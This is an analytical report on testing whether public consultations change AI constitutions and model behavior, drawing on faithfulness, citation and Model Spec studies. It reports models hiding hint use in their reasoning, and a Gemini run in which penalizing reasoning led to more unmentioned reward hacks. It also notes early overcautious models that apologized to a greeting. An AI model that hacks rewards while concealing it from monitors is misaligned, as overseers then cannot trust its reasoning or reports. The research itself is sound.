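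These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, an updated model and a broader definition could explain the difference. Even on identical transcripts, two methods gave different results. A Sonnet judge, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 69.7% overall and 53.9% for the professor hint. The second method gave 82.6% and 97.3%. It accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", and consulted a panel of three AI judges only when it found none. Many models probably mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. A consultation report can likewise quote participants near a rule without claiming that they caused it.

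A user who sees only the final answer would miss most mentions of the hint. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, came closer to public input by planting preferences instead of answers. In one scenario, a model writes about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees for a user who is liberal or conservative. The preference appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it is either stated outright or implied by material such as emails. The reasoning counted only if it included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the preference, rather than just a mention of it.

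All 15 models stated that decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. To count silent influence, Gema and colleagues combine two rates:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

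If half of a model's answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of all answers follow it silently. A low rate of silent adoption can mean that the model is open about its reasons or that it rarely follows the preference, and a tester has to report both rates to show which. On every model, silent adoption was more common when the preference came through a tool than in the message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points.

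Input from a consultation usually reaches a model through training, so the prompt may contain nothing about it that could appear in the model's reasoning. If that reasoning often omits even a preference stated in the prompt, then the lack of any mention of a consultation is very weak evidence that the consultation had no effect.

In a cue test, a model can match the hint by chance. With four options, a model that switches from its first answer at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time, and the researcher will count that as influence. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using only wrong hints, keeping only questions that the model answers correctly without them, and asking open-ended questions, where a random guess would rarely match the hint. Gema and colleagues also ran each scenario without the user's preference, and kept a result only if the model took no firm position in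 that run. This removes many chance matches but not all, because a model may take a side for some other reason and still happen to agree with the user.

The problem also occurs outside the artificial setting of planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions without hints and looked for inconsistencies, such as giving the same answer to two contradictory questions with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still failed some of these checks.

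The standard cue test detects cases where a hint changes a model's answer but the model doesn't acknowledge it (the lower left cell of the table). It misses cases where a model credits a hint that made no difference, because researchers read the reasoning only when the answer has changed. Work on citations covers this second error.

### Citations that did no work

Many chatbots and search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents, puts them in the prompt, and has the model write an answer that cites them. People who check these citations usually ask whether the document supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that this isn't enough, because a model can correctly cite a document that had no effect on its answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany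 may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite a document that supports that answer. They call this post-rationalization.

They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In this report's terms, the second condition is agreement and the third is close to responsiveness.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations, for post-rationalization. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and ran the model again. The phrase alone carried no information, so if the model cited the altered document for it, the model had probably matched the words. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant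 but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, and added a control. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead of the article, which was still in the prompt.

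As a control, Khan and Bhuyan run the same prompt without the planted words, then subtract the control rate from the planted rate. For relevant but uncited passages, the difference was between 9% and 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 57% for Command R+, because the model was different and Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, while Wallat and colleagues counted only those in which the original phrase reappeared. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies "up to 57%" to current systems in general, although that figure comes from one model and one way of placing the phrase.

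The control made the greatest difference when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation, the model cited the altered passages in 79% to 90% of cases, but without the planted words the rate was 100%, because the passages had been chosen for being cited. The high rate came entirely from that choice, though without the control it would have looked like widespread post-rationalization. The same mistake is easy to make with a consultation. If 80% of the public's proposals appear in the final constitution, the tester still has to know how many would have appeared had nobody proposed them. Nearly all of the popular ones, such as honesty, might have.

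A citation that moves shows that the model places citations partly by matching words. It doesn't prove that the original passage had no effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the added text leaves the way the model reaches its answer unchanged, which nobody can confirm without examining the model's internal workings. A more direct test removes the cited document. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for this, where *c* is a claim in the answer and *d* is a document:

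score(*d*, *c*) = Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed)

Suppose a model answers "Berlin" 98% of the time with the document and 97% without it. The score is the difference, 0.01, so the citation is correct but the document contributed almost nothing. A low score can also occur because a second document supports the same claim. Altering the document is often more informative than removing it. If the altered document names Bonn as the capital and the model still answers "Berlin" and cites the document, the answer can't have come from it.

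Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5 with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, using a reward for correct final answers. Two of the agents misplaced citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 7 points, so a small improvement is still possible, but the reward didn't encourage one.

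The people who write up a consultation can also post-rationalize. Staff may settle on a rule, then search the comments for one that supports it and quote it beside the rule. The quotation is genuine and supports the rule, but the rule would have been there without it. Regulators sometimes cite public comments this way without changing their rule. To check a particular rule, the tester can give separate drafting teams the comments with the request for that rule left in, removed or reversed, and see which teams write the rule.

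### Knowing the rules and following them

A model's knowledge of its constitution is also poor evidence of whether the constitution affects its behavior. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced its values document before the document was published, but this didn't show how often its answers complied with the document. A model's statement that it agrees with a principle also doesn't show how often it follows that principle.

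The experiment by Gema and colleagues shows roughly how far understanding and action can differ. When eleven of their models read the planted material on its own and had to identify which side the user favored, each was right more than 80% of the time. In the main task, where all 15 models could use the same material, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference. A comprehension quiz would therefore have badly overestimated the effect on the answers. Following the preference less often isn't a failure, since a chatbot arguably shouldn't adapt its politics to the user.

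Measuring compliance directly requires a person or a model to judge answers against the rules, and that judge has a lot of freedom in how to apply them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this freedom in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They had language models derive short lists of principles from records of which of two answers people preferred, then applied each list to new pairs of answers by different methods. In one method, a model read the whole list and picked an answer, while in another, a model applied each principle separately and the majority decided. Given the same list, these two methods picked the same answer 73.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

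The choice of judge mattered as well. When two different models both thought that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favored 73.0% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Rewriting vague principles using examples where they had failed, and discarding weak ones, raised agreement between the two methods to 78.4%. Careful drafters might do better than this automatic procedure. Even so, a claim that a model follows its constitution 90% of the time means little without the name of the judge and the method, and a tester comparing arms has to use the same judge and method for all of them.

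Splitting the constitution into small items can narrow the judge's freedom. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving needlessly harsh feedback, each with its own definition and scale. Some items can't be scored from a single answer. Agreement with a user, for example, may be flattery or an honest judgment, so the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets fresh answers, and checks whether the substance changes. This adds a small counterfactual test to the measure of compliance, which catches flattery that a judge who read only the original answer could easily mistake for sincerity.

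Gaebler and colleagues also showed that a model's behavior can change while the constitution stays the same. They scored candidate answers on each item in the constitution, computed a weighted total for each answer, and fine-tuned three open-weight models on the answers with the highest totals. Then they raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and repeated the training with the same prompts, candidate answers and procedure. All three models became more conservative, including on political topics left out of the training.

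Here the model's behavior changed in a way that the rule document did not show. If a developer took such weights from a survey of the public's priorities, the survey could change the model's behavior considerably, yet a search of the constitution would find none of the public's ideas. Counting public ideas in the text can therefore underestimate the public's influence as well as exaggerate it.

### When training changes only the talk

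The cue tests above examined models that had already been trained. Training can also push a model's explanations and its behavior in different directions, which makes it hard to judge a consultation by what the resulting model writes about itself.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time, so the model could get about that share of the answers right just by copying them. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study found the same pattern, with models mentioning hints less than 2% of the time when training led them to exploit the hints for reward.

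In those experiments the reward did not depend on the reasoning. Google has described what happened when it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work on a new model in October 2026, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The passage concerns reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that doesn't do the task as intended. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

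Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often words associated with hacking appeared. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring only the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working.

By a rough calculation, the 61% drop in hacking-related words greatly overstates the drop in openly mentioned hacks. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80, or about a tenth.

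Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the penalty. The mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, which is the main reason to think the penalty caused the drop. However, there appears to have been only one run of each kind, so some of the difference could be run-to-run variation.

Public input could have a similar effect. Suppose participants ask for a chatbot that doesn't flatter people, and an AI judge penalizes flattery in both the reasoning and the answer. The model may stop writing "the user is hoping for praise" in its reasoning but keep flattering users in its answers. The developer could then truthfully report that flattery had nearly vanished from the reasoning.

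A model's explanations can continue to reflect its behavior. In the arithmetic experiment, four changes to the training procedure each made the model mention the hints much more often. The researchers then altered the hints to test what the answers depended on, and found that the hints now affected the answers mainly through the written reasoning. So the added mentions were part of how the model reached its answers, at least in this narrow task, where the researchers knew exactly which influence to look for.

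In a retraining test, the tester should therefore score each model's behavior separately from its talk. Gema and colleagues did this within single responses by giving one judge only the reasoning and another only the answer, so that a candid explanation could not affect the judgment of the answer. A tester can also ask each model to describe its own habits. In the earlier invented example, a 40-point rise in support for a chatbot that gives its views caused a 10-point rise in the share of contested questions on which it did so, a slope of 0.25. Suppose the tester also asks the models many times whether they give their views on such questions, and the share of "yes" answers rises from 20% to 80%. The slope for talk is 60/40, or 1.5, six times the slope for behavior. If the share of questions on which the chatbot gave a view had not changed, the consultation would have changed how the chatbot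 describes itself but not how it answers contested questions.

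## Where can public input be lost before training begins?

Public input can be lost before training begins, either when opinions are summarized or when the summary is turned into rules. If reversing the input doesn't change a retrained model's behavior, the real and reversed opinions may have produced the same summary, or different summaries may have produced the same rules. In either case, every arm of the experiment would have trained on nearly identical text. An organizer can check both steps without training a model by rerunning each step on different input and comparing the resulting documents.

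### From many opinions to one statement

A consultation with a thousand participants produces far more text than the people drafting rules can use, so someone has to condense it. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Science* in 2024, does this with language models. It writes statements of common ground for small groups and plays no part in training chatbots, but summarizing any public input is a similar task.

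Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, and Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe the procedure:

1. Each participant writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these paragraphs.
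3. A second model predicts, from each participant's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects one draft.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run four times. The participants then rank the four selected drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
6. Participants write critiques of the winner, and the system drafts revised statements for them to rank.

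*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that in tests with over 5,700 participants, more than 56% preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended up less divided. But a statement can win wide approval by leaving out whatever people disagree about, so approval doesn't show whose opinions shaped the text.

The researchers therefore measured influence separately. An embedding model turned each opinion, and the winning statement, into a vector, which is a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A regression then looked for the mixture of opinion vectors that came closest to the statement's vector. In simplified form:

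*s* ≈ *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*o*ₙ

Here *s* is the vector for the statement, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the vectors for the *n* opinions, and each weight *w* is how much one opinion contributes to the mixture. The researchers split participants into a majority and a minority by whether they initially agreed or disagreed with the question, then compared the weights of the two groups' opinions.

In a hypothetical group of five, four people want a lower voting age and one doesn't. If opinions count in proportion to numbers, the dissenter's paragraph should carry about 20% of the weight. In the first round of the real experiment, views were weighted roughly in proportion. But after the critiques, the statements gave minority views more than their share, as if the one dissenter in five had 30% of the weight. A plausible reason is that people who dislike a draft ask for more changes than people who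 like it.

The weights measure resemblance, not causation. Suppose the dissenter writes that schools should teach more about politics, and the language model would have put that sentence into almost any statement about the voting age. The regression would attribute the sentence to the dissenter even though it would have appeared anyway. Embeddings can also place "the voting age should fall" and "the voting age should not fall" close together, because they share a topic and nearly all their words. The analysis is good evidence that the statements did not simply leave out minority views, but it doesn't show how the statements would have differed if the minority had written something else.

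### An average is not a guarantee

Chooi and colleagues object that the finding about minorities holds only on average across the experiments. In ten groups like the one above, the dissenter could carry 40% of the weight in five and none in the other five. The average would be exactly proportional, but half the dissenters would have had no influence.

They trace the risk to the voting rule. The Schulze method is majoritarian, so a draft that beats every rival in head-to-head votes wins, however narrow the margins and however much the losing side hates it. In their example, a language model produces 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. The insulting summary wins if voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one.

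Their alternative gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition *T* out of *n* voters blocks a draft if all its members prefer the same large set of other drafts, *S*, and that set is big enough:

share of drafts in *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + *ε*

When *ε* is zero, 30% of the participants can block a draft if they all rank the same set of more than 70% of the drafts above it. In the insult example, any group of more than 1% of the participants could block the insult, because the other 99 drafts make up 99% of the total. Raising *ε* makes blocking harder, so the smallest *ε* at which no group can block a draft measures how far that draft falls short of common ground.

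In experiments using preferences that ChatGPT generated for made-up personas, the Schulze method sometimes chose drafts that fell far short by this measure. Statements written directly by a language model usually did well, but much less well when the model wasn't properly tuned to the population. Chooi and colleagues also prove that the number of drafts a system needs grows roughly with 1/*ε*², so halving the shortfall *ε* takes about four times as many drafts.

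The veto protects people from the statements they like least, but it doesn't entitle them to a sentence that expresses their views. Its protection also depends on which drafts the language model tends to write. If the model rarely produces anything a minority likes, that minority has few drafts to prefer over a bad one. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must already find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable.

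### Checking what a summary leaves out

Zaghouani proposes a more direct measure of what disappears. Participants or facilitators flag the critiques that matter most, and a program finds the clause in the summary that is closest in meaning to each one:

erasure = sum over critiques of importance × (1 − similarity to the closest clause)

A critique with an importance of 2 adds 1.2 to the total if the closest clause has a similarity of 0.4, and 0.2 if the similarity is 0.9. The total is easy to compute for any summary, but it has the same weakness as the regression because it compares meanings by their embeddings. Zaghouani recommends that people, not models, judge how well a summary represents its sources, citing a study with 2,000 expert evaluations in which AI judges consistently overrated AI answers.

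Zaghouani suggests testing cause by removing a contribution, having the system write the summary again, and checking whether the clause it seemed to inspire is still there. This counterfactual test covers only the summary. It takes a few minutes of computing, so an organizer can run it hundreds of times, including runs with nothing removed to show how often the clause drops out by chance. If several people made the same point, the organizer has to remove every contribution that makes it. Zaghouani presents the whole scheme as a blueprint for others to test.

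OpenAI's 2025 survey is a real case of condensing public input, with some testing. Participants ranked answers, rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into two datasets in *CoVal*. Language models first removed items that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as a request to "be neutral and take a position on one side". About 15,000 criteria remained, an average of 15.4 for each of 986 prompts. The shorter dataset keeps at most four per prompt, chosen because they had high average ratings and did not conflict with one another. Anthropic's organizers also filtered public statements before drafting their constitution.

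The published examples show some of what was lost. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes a request to give relevant Islamic context and a request to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Both had positive average ratings, but neither is among the final four criteria. When a summary has to be consistent, a disagreement can drop out altogether. A developer who trained a model on the four criteria would leave the decision about whether to bring up religion to the model's existing behavior.

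Hitzig and colleagues found that the short list, which dropped about three quarters of the criteria, did about as well as the full list on their main test. They had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts, then scored the same answers by how well they met the criteria. Scores from the full list ordered pairs of answers the same way as the crowd's combined ranking 75% of the time, compared with 76% for the short list.

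But the crowd's combined ranking is an average, so it can hide the loss of minority views. If a fifth of participants want the opposite of what everyone else wants, a summary that drops their criteria may predict the average better than one that keeps them. A test for minority views would score the two lists separately against the rankings of people whose ratings went against the crowd. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

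### From rankings to draft rules

OpenAI ran the survey mainly to find possible changes to the Model Spec. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, which excluded most of the world's population. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. A model wrote three of the answers to represent different opinions about the ideal answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

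OpenAI chose the prompts to match parts of the Spec where people might reasonably differ, such as fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. This made good use of participants' time but limited what they could object to. Someone who thought the Spec had left out an important subject had no pair of answers they could use to show it.

OpenAI compared the rankings with the Spec using the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the Spec and ranks the same four answers as the Spec seems to require. When the Ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about whether a chatbot may produce political, sexual or graphic content, or criticize pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

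The survey figure measures agreement with the Spec rather than influence on it, because OpenAI had written the Spec before the survey. If the figure counts pairs of answers, it would have been 20% had every participant ranked the answers in exactly the reverse order. It would have been 20% whether the company then rewrote much of the Spec in response or published the figure and kept the text.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of agreement. OpenAI notes that the ranker had earlier training on human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec. It may agree with participants partly because that training taught it to favor answers people generally like. A simple check would be to give it a blank Spec, or one with some rules reversed. If it still agreed with participants 75% of the time, the text of the Spec would account for only about 5 of the 80 percentage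 points.

OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in where participants and the ranker disagreed, suggested new wording, and kept the wording that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or were irrelevant to each one.

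The automated method had two versions, one that read conversations in large batches and one that read them one at a time, and their proposals overlapped considerably. This overlap makes it less likely that the proposals arose by chance, but it doesn't rule out bias, because both versions relied on the same ranker. OpenAI says the results could change with a different underlying model. The method also selects proposals that raise agreement with the crowd, so the selection itself partly explains any higher agreement afterwards. Measuring agreement with participants whose rankings weren't used in the selection would be a fairer test.

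The researcher caught at least one idea that the automated method missed. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. If OpenAI had used only the automated method, that idea would have been lost at this step, and nothing in the resulting proposals would have shown that anyone had raised it.

Both methods infer a general rule from a preference about one conversation. A participant who prefers a blunt answer about a tax policy may want blunter political answers in general, or may only have found the other three too long. OpenAI concedes that judging this is "not an exact science" and that the only way to be sure would be to ask the participants, which it did not do. The Habermas Machine returned its drafts to the people who had written the opinions, and a whole round on one question, including their critiques,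 took about 15 minutes. The critiques changed the outcome by giving minority views more weight, so leaving out this step may disadvantage people with minority views the most.

### Which proposals reached the Spec

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted something that the Spec's principles already implied, from changes of principle, where they wanted something that the principles ruled out. It said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. Under the usual procedure for changing the Spec, OpenAI says, anyone in the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments gives final approval.

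Reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, practical constraints and changes to products or behavior that were "already in flight". If a change was already under way, the survey may have supported it without causing it.

Two secondary summaries, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), list one proposal that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI declined to allow it because of the risk of individually targeted persuasion on a large scale. A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

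Readers can follow these subjects in the published Spec from the April 2025 version, which OpenAI released before it reported the survey, to the October 2025 version.

| Subject | OpenAI's response | Spec of April 2025 | Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer wording | Permission for general persuasive content, including for or against a specific politician | Permission for content aimed at a broad or unspecified audience, whatever its subject |
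| Political content tailored to manipulate a person or group | No change | Ban | Same ban |
| Erotica | Delay | Ban, with exceptions for contexts such as science and news | Essentially the same ban |
| Criticism of pseudoscience | Not covered in the two summaries | No example | New example in which the model criticizes "conversion therapy" |

The one change that the summaries describe as adopted is small. The April text already contained the phrase about specific politicians, parties and campaigns, but OwnYourAI quotes an earlier wording without it, which makes the revision look like a new freedom. The new wording drops the word "persuasive" and emphasizes the audience, so it may help a model that was unsure about other kinds of political writing. But the section's four worked examples, which include a speech for a candidate and a letter playing on a neighbor's insecurities, involve the same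 requests in both versions, and whether a model may fulfill each one has not changed.

The refusals in those examples did become friendlier. In April, the right response to the request for a manipulative letter was a one-line apology. In October, it was a refusal with a reason and an offer to draft a letter that isn't personally targeted. OpenAI rewrote refusals in the same way for requests to build a bomb and to recruit for ISIS, which suggests a general change of policy. OpenAI says it generated the survey's sample answers before its work on "safe completions", a method of training models to help as far as is safe instead of simply refusing. That work is a likelier cause of the change than the survey, though the survey may have added support.

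The new example about pseudoscience is more likely to have come from the survey. Participants' judgments about criticism of pseudoscience had differed from the ranker's, and the April text had no example of such criticism, but the October text does. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. The model should write it, and refusing counts as a violation. The survey probably prompted this addition, but the Spec doesn't give a source for the example, and staff could have added it after seeing a model refuse a similar request.

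OpenAI's handling of erotica shows that a company can do what the public asked for without the survey having caused it. The April Spec already noted that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Spec came out in May 2024, and that OpenAI was exploring one. In August 2025 the company put off the participants' proposal. By mid-October it had said that it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT for adults, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. The Spec released later that month still contained the ban and the note that OpenAI was exploring a change. The announcement gave participants the decision they had asked for, but OpenAI was already considering it before it published their answers.

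In this small set of cases, OpenAI clarified the Spec where participants agreed with its principles, and made no immediate change where they wanted more than the company was ready to allow. A process in which the public had no influence over principles would produce the same pattern, much as governments can pick convenient proposals from a consultation. A process that used good judgment about risk would also produce it. Participants ranked answers one conversation at a time, and nobody asked them to consider what would happen if millions of people used a chatbot to write targeted political messages. OpenAI gives this as a reason for wanting more deliberation and expert advice before making larger changes.

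### Did the models then behave differently?

There is little public evidence on whether the models changed along with the text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents test scenarios that measure how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over successive models, and attributes only a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. These results bear on whether training works, but they don't separate out compliance with the sentences that came from the survey. Scores could rise every year even if nobody outside the company had influenced the Spec.

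The order of events is another difficulty. OpenAI tries to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and describes much of the writing as translating existing work on behavior and safety into simpler language. A new sentence in the Spec may therefore record a decision that staff had already begun to train into the models. If the behavior appears soon after the sentence, both may have come from that earlier decision.

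Hitzig and colleagues used the participants' criteria to score several models, including GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.2. On the short list, which had four criteria per prompt, the models generally met at least two. This shows agreement with the participants' criteria, but not that their input influenced the models. Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to consultation. Versions that reason before answering met more of the criteria than their chat counterparts. For example, participants wanted a short script for a parent's difficult conversation with a child, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 supplied one while the chat version did not. A later model might therefore score higher simply because its answers are more thorough.

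A before-and-after test would need prompts that should get different answers under the April and October texts. Few prompts about political content meet this condition, so even a model that followed both versions perfectly would behave almost identically under them. The pseudoscience example is more promising. A tester could ask models from before and after October 2025 to criticize a range of discredited practices, and also make requests that the Spec treats the same way in both versions. If willingness rose only for the criticism requests, that would suggest that the new example, or the decision behind it, had an effect. Telling those two apart would still require separately trained models, with and without the example.

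Outsiders can test the drafting step much more easily, because OpenAI has released the survey data. They could reverse participants' rankings on one subject, such as political content, leave the rest unchanged, and run a version of the automated method on both datasets with the April Spec as the starting point. If the proposed rules on political content moved in opposite directions and the others stayed the same, the drafting step would have preserved the public's input. If both datasets produced similar proposals, the input would have been lost before any reviewer saw it. The comparison would leave out participants' written explanations, unless someone rewrote them to match the reversed rankings. It also wouldn't test internal review, where OpenAI refused the requests for tailored political content and delayed those for erotica. Only OpenAI could repeat that step with different input.

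## Does training on a publicly written constitution produce a different model?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works on public input to AI, had a sample of Americans write and vote on rules for a chatbot. They trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution for comparison. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

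The two models scored about the same on most tests, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and answered some questions differently. It is harder to say how much of the difference the participants caused, because the researchers replaced the whole constitution at once and trained only one model on each version.

### How 1,002 people produced 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. The organizers accepted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilot runs without this filter, people submitted confused or off-topic statements. The filter probably excluded a large part of the public in 2023.

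Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant (the published average of 34 is per statement). The organizers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that no constitution could fulfill, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity. That left 275 statements, and the average participant had voted on at most one in seven of them.

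To decide which statements to keep, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. Here it found two, with about 65% and 35% of the participants. The score for a statement *s* is the estimated share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together:

GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A, *s*) × *P*(agree | group B, *s*)

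The score multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement, however many groups there are. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, which amounts to about 76% of all participants. Its score is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. A statement that 87% of each group supports scores about 0.76. The score favors ideas that both groups like over ideas that are popular only in the larger group.

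The organizers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, rather than fixing a required level of support in advance. They wanted the two texts to be comparable, and they worried that training might fail on a constitution of unusual length. The resulting cutoff was a score of 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in both groups. The median score was 0.70, so slightly more than half of the statements fell below the cutoff.

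Statements that divided the groups dropped out, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose keeping such disagreements by marking a provision as contested and printing the minority's version beside the main one. They simulated the drafting process but didn't train a model on such a text, so it is unclear how a model would learn from two conflicting versions.

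Finally, the organizers merged statements with similar meanings and reworded them to begin "Choose the response that...". For example, three statements about disability became one principle, favoring the response that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The finished constitution had 75 principles. Merging prevented an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it, but it also discarded information about how much people cared. In their October 2023 announcement, Huang and colleagues said they were unsure whether merging was the right choice. The votes determined only which ideas were included, so an idea with 98% support counted no more than one with 86%.

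The published lists show that at least nine principles in the public's constitution came almost word for word from the organizers, who started the process with 21 statements of their own to show participants what a statement should look like. Seven of the 21 were inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and five of those seven are in the final version. The organizers thought it unlikely that their statements made a material difference, since participants added so many others. One of the five is about respect for human rights, including freedom and protection from discrimination. The announcement gives it as an example of overlap between the two constitutions, although the organizers had supplied it. The two divisive statements about the common good and individual liberty were also among the 21.

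Participants voted on the starter statements, and those on obedience to the user, support for democracy and respect for non-Western perspectives are missing from the final text. The starter statements that remain therefore had wide support, but this doesn't show that participants thought of them.

### Two models that differed only in their constitution

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the 75 principles alongside the 58 that the company had written for Claude, which the researchers called the standard constitution. By their count, the two texts share about half of their concepts. The public constitution puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. More than half of its principles encourage good behavior, with wording such as "most friendly", while the standard constitution focuses on discouraging bad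 behavior.

The researchers trained a public model and a standard model in the same two steps. First, the model criticized and rewrote its own answers using the constitution's principles, then trained on the rewrites. Next, it went through reinforcement learning based on an AI judge's choices between pairs of answers. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, a small model Anthropic offered at the time, and had the same pretraining data, human feedback on helpfulness, training prompts, settings, number of steps and random seeds. The researchers also tested Claude Instant 1.2 to check that their training had worked, but its product features made it unsuitable for a clean comparison.

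The training took several attempts to get right. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their earlier inappropriate and harmful responses. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in both models, so the change doesn't bias the comparison. It does show how much a chatbot's manner can depend on a setting that appears in neither constitution.

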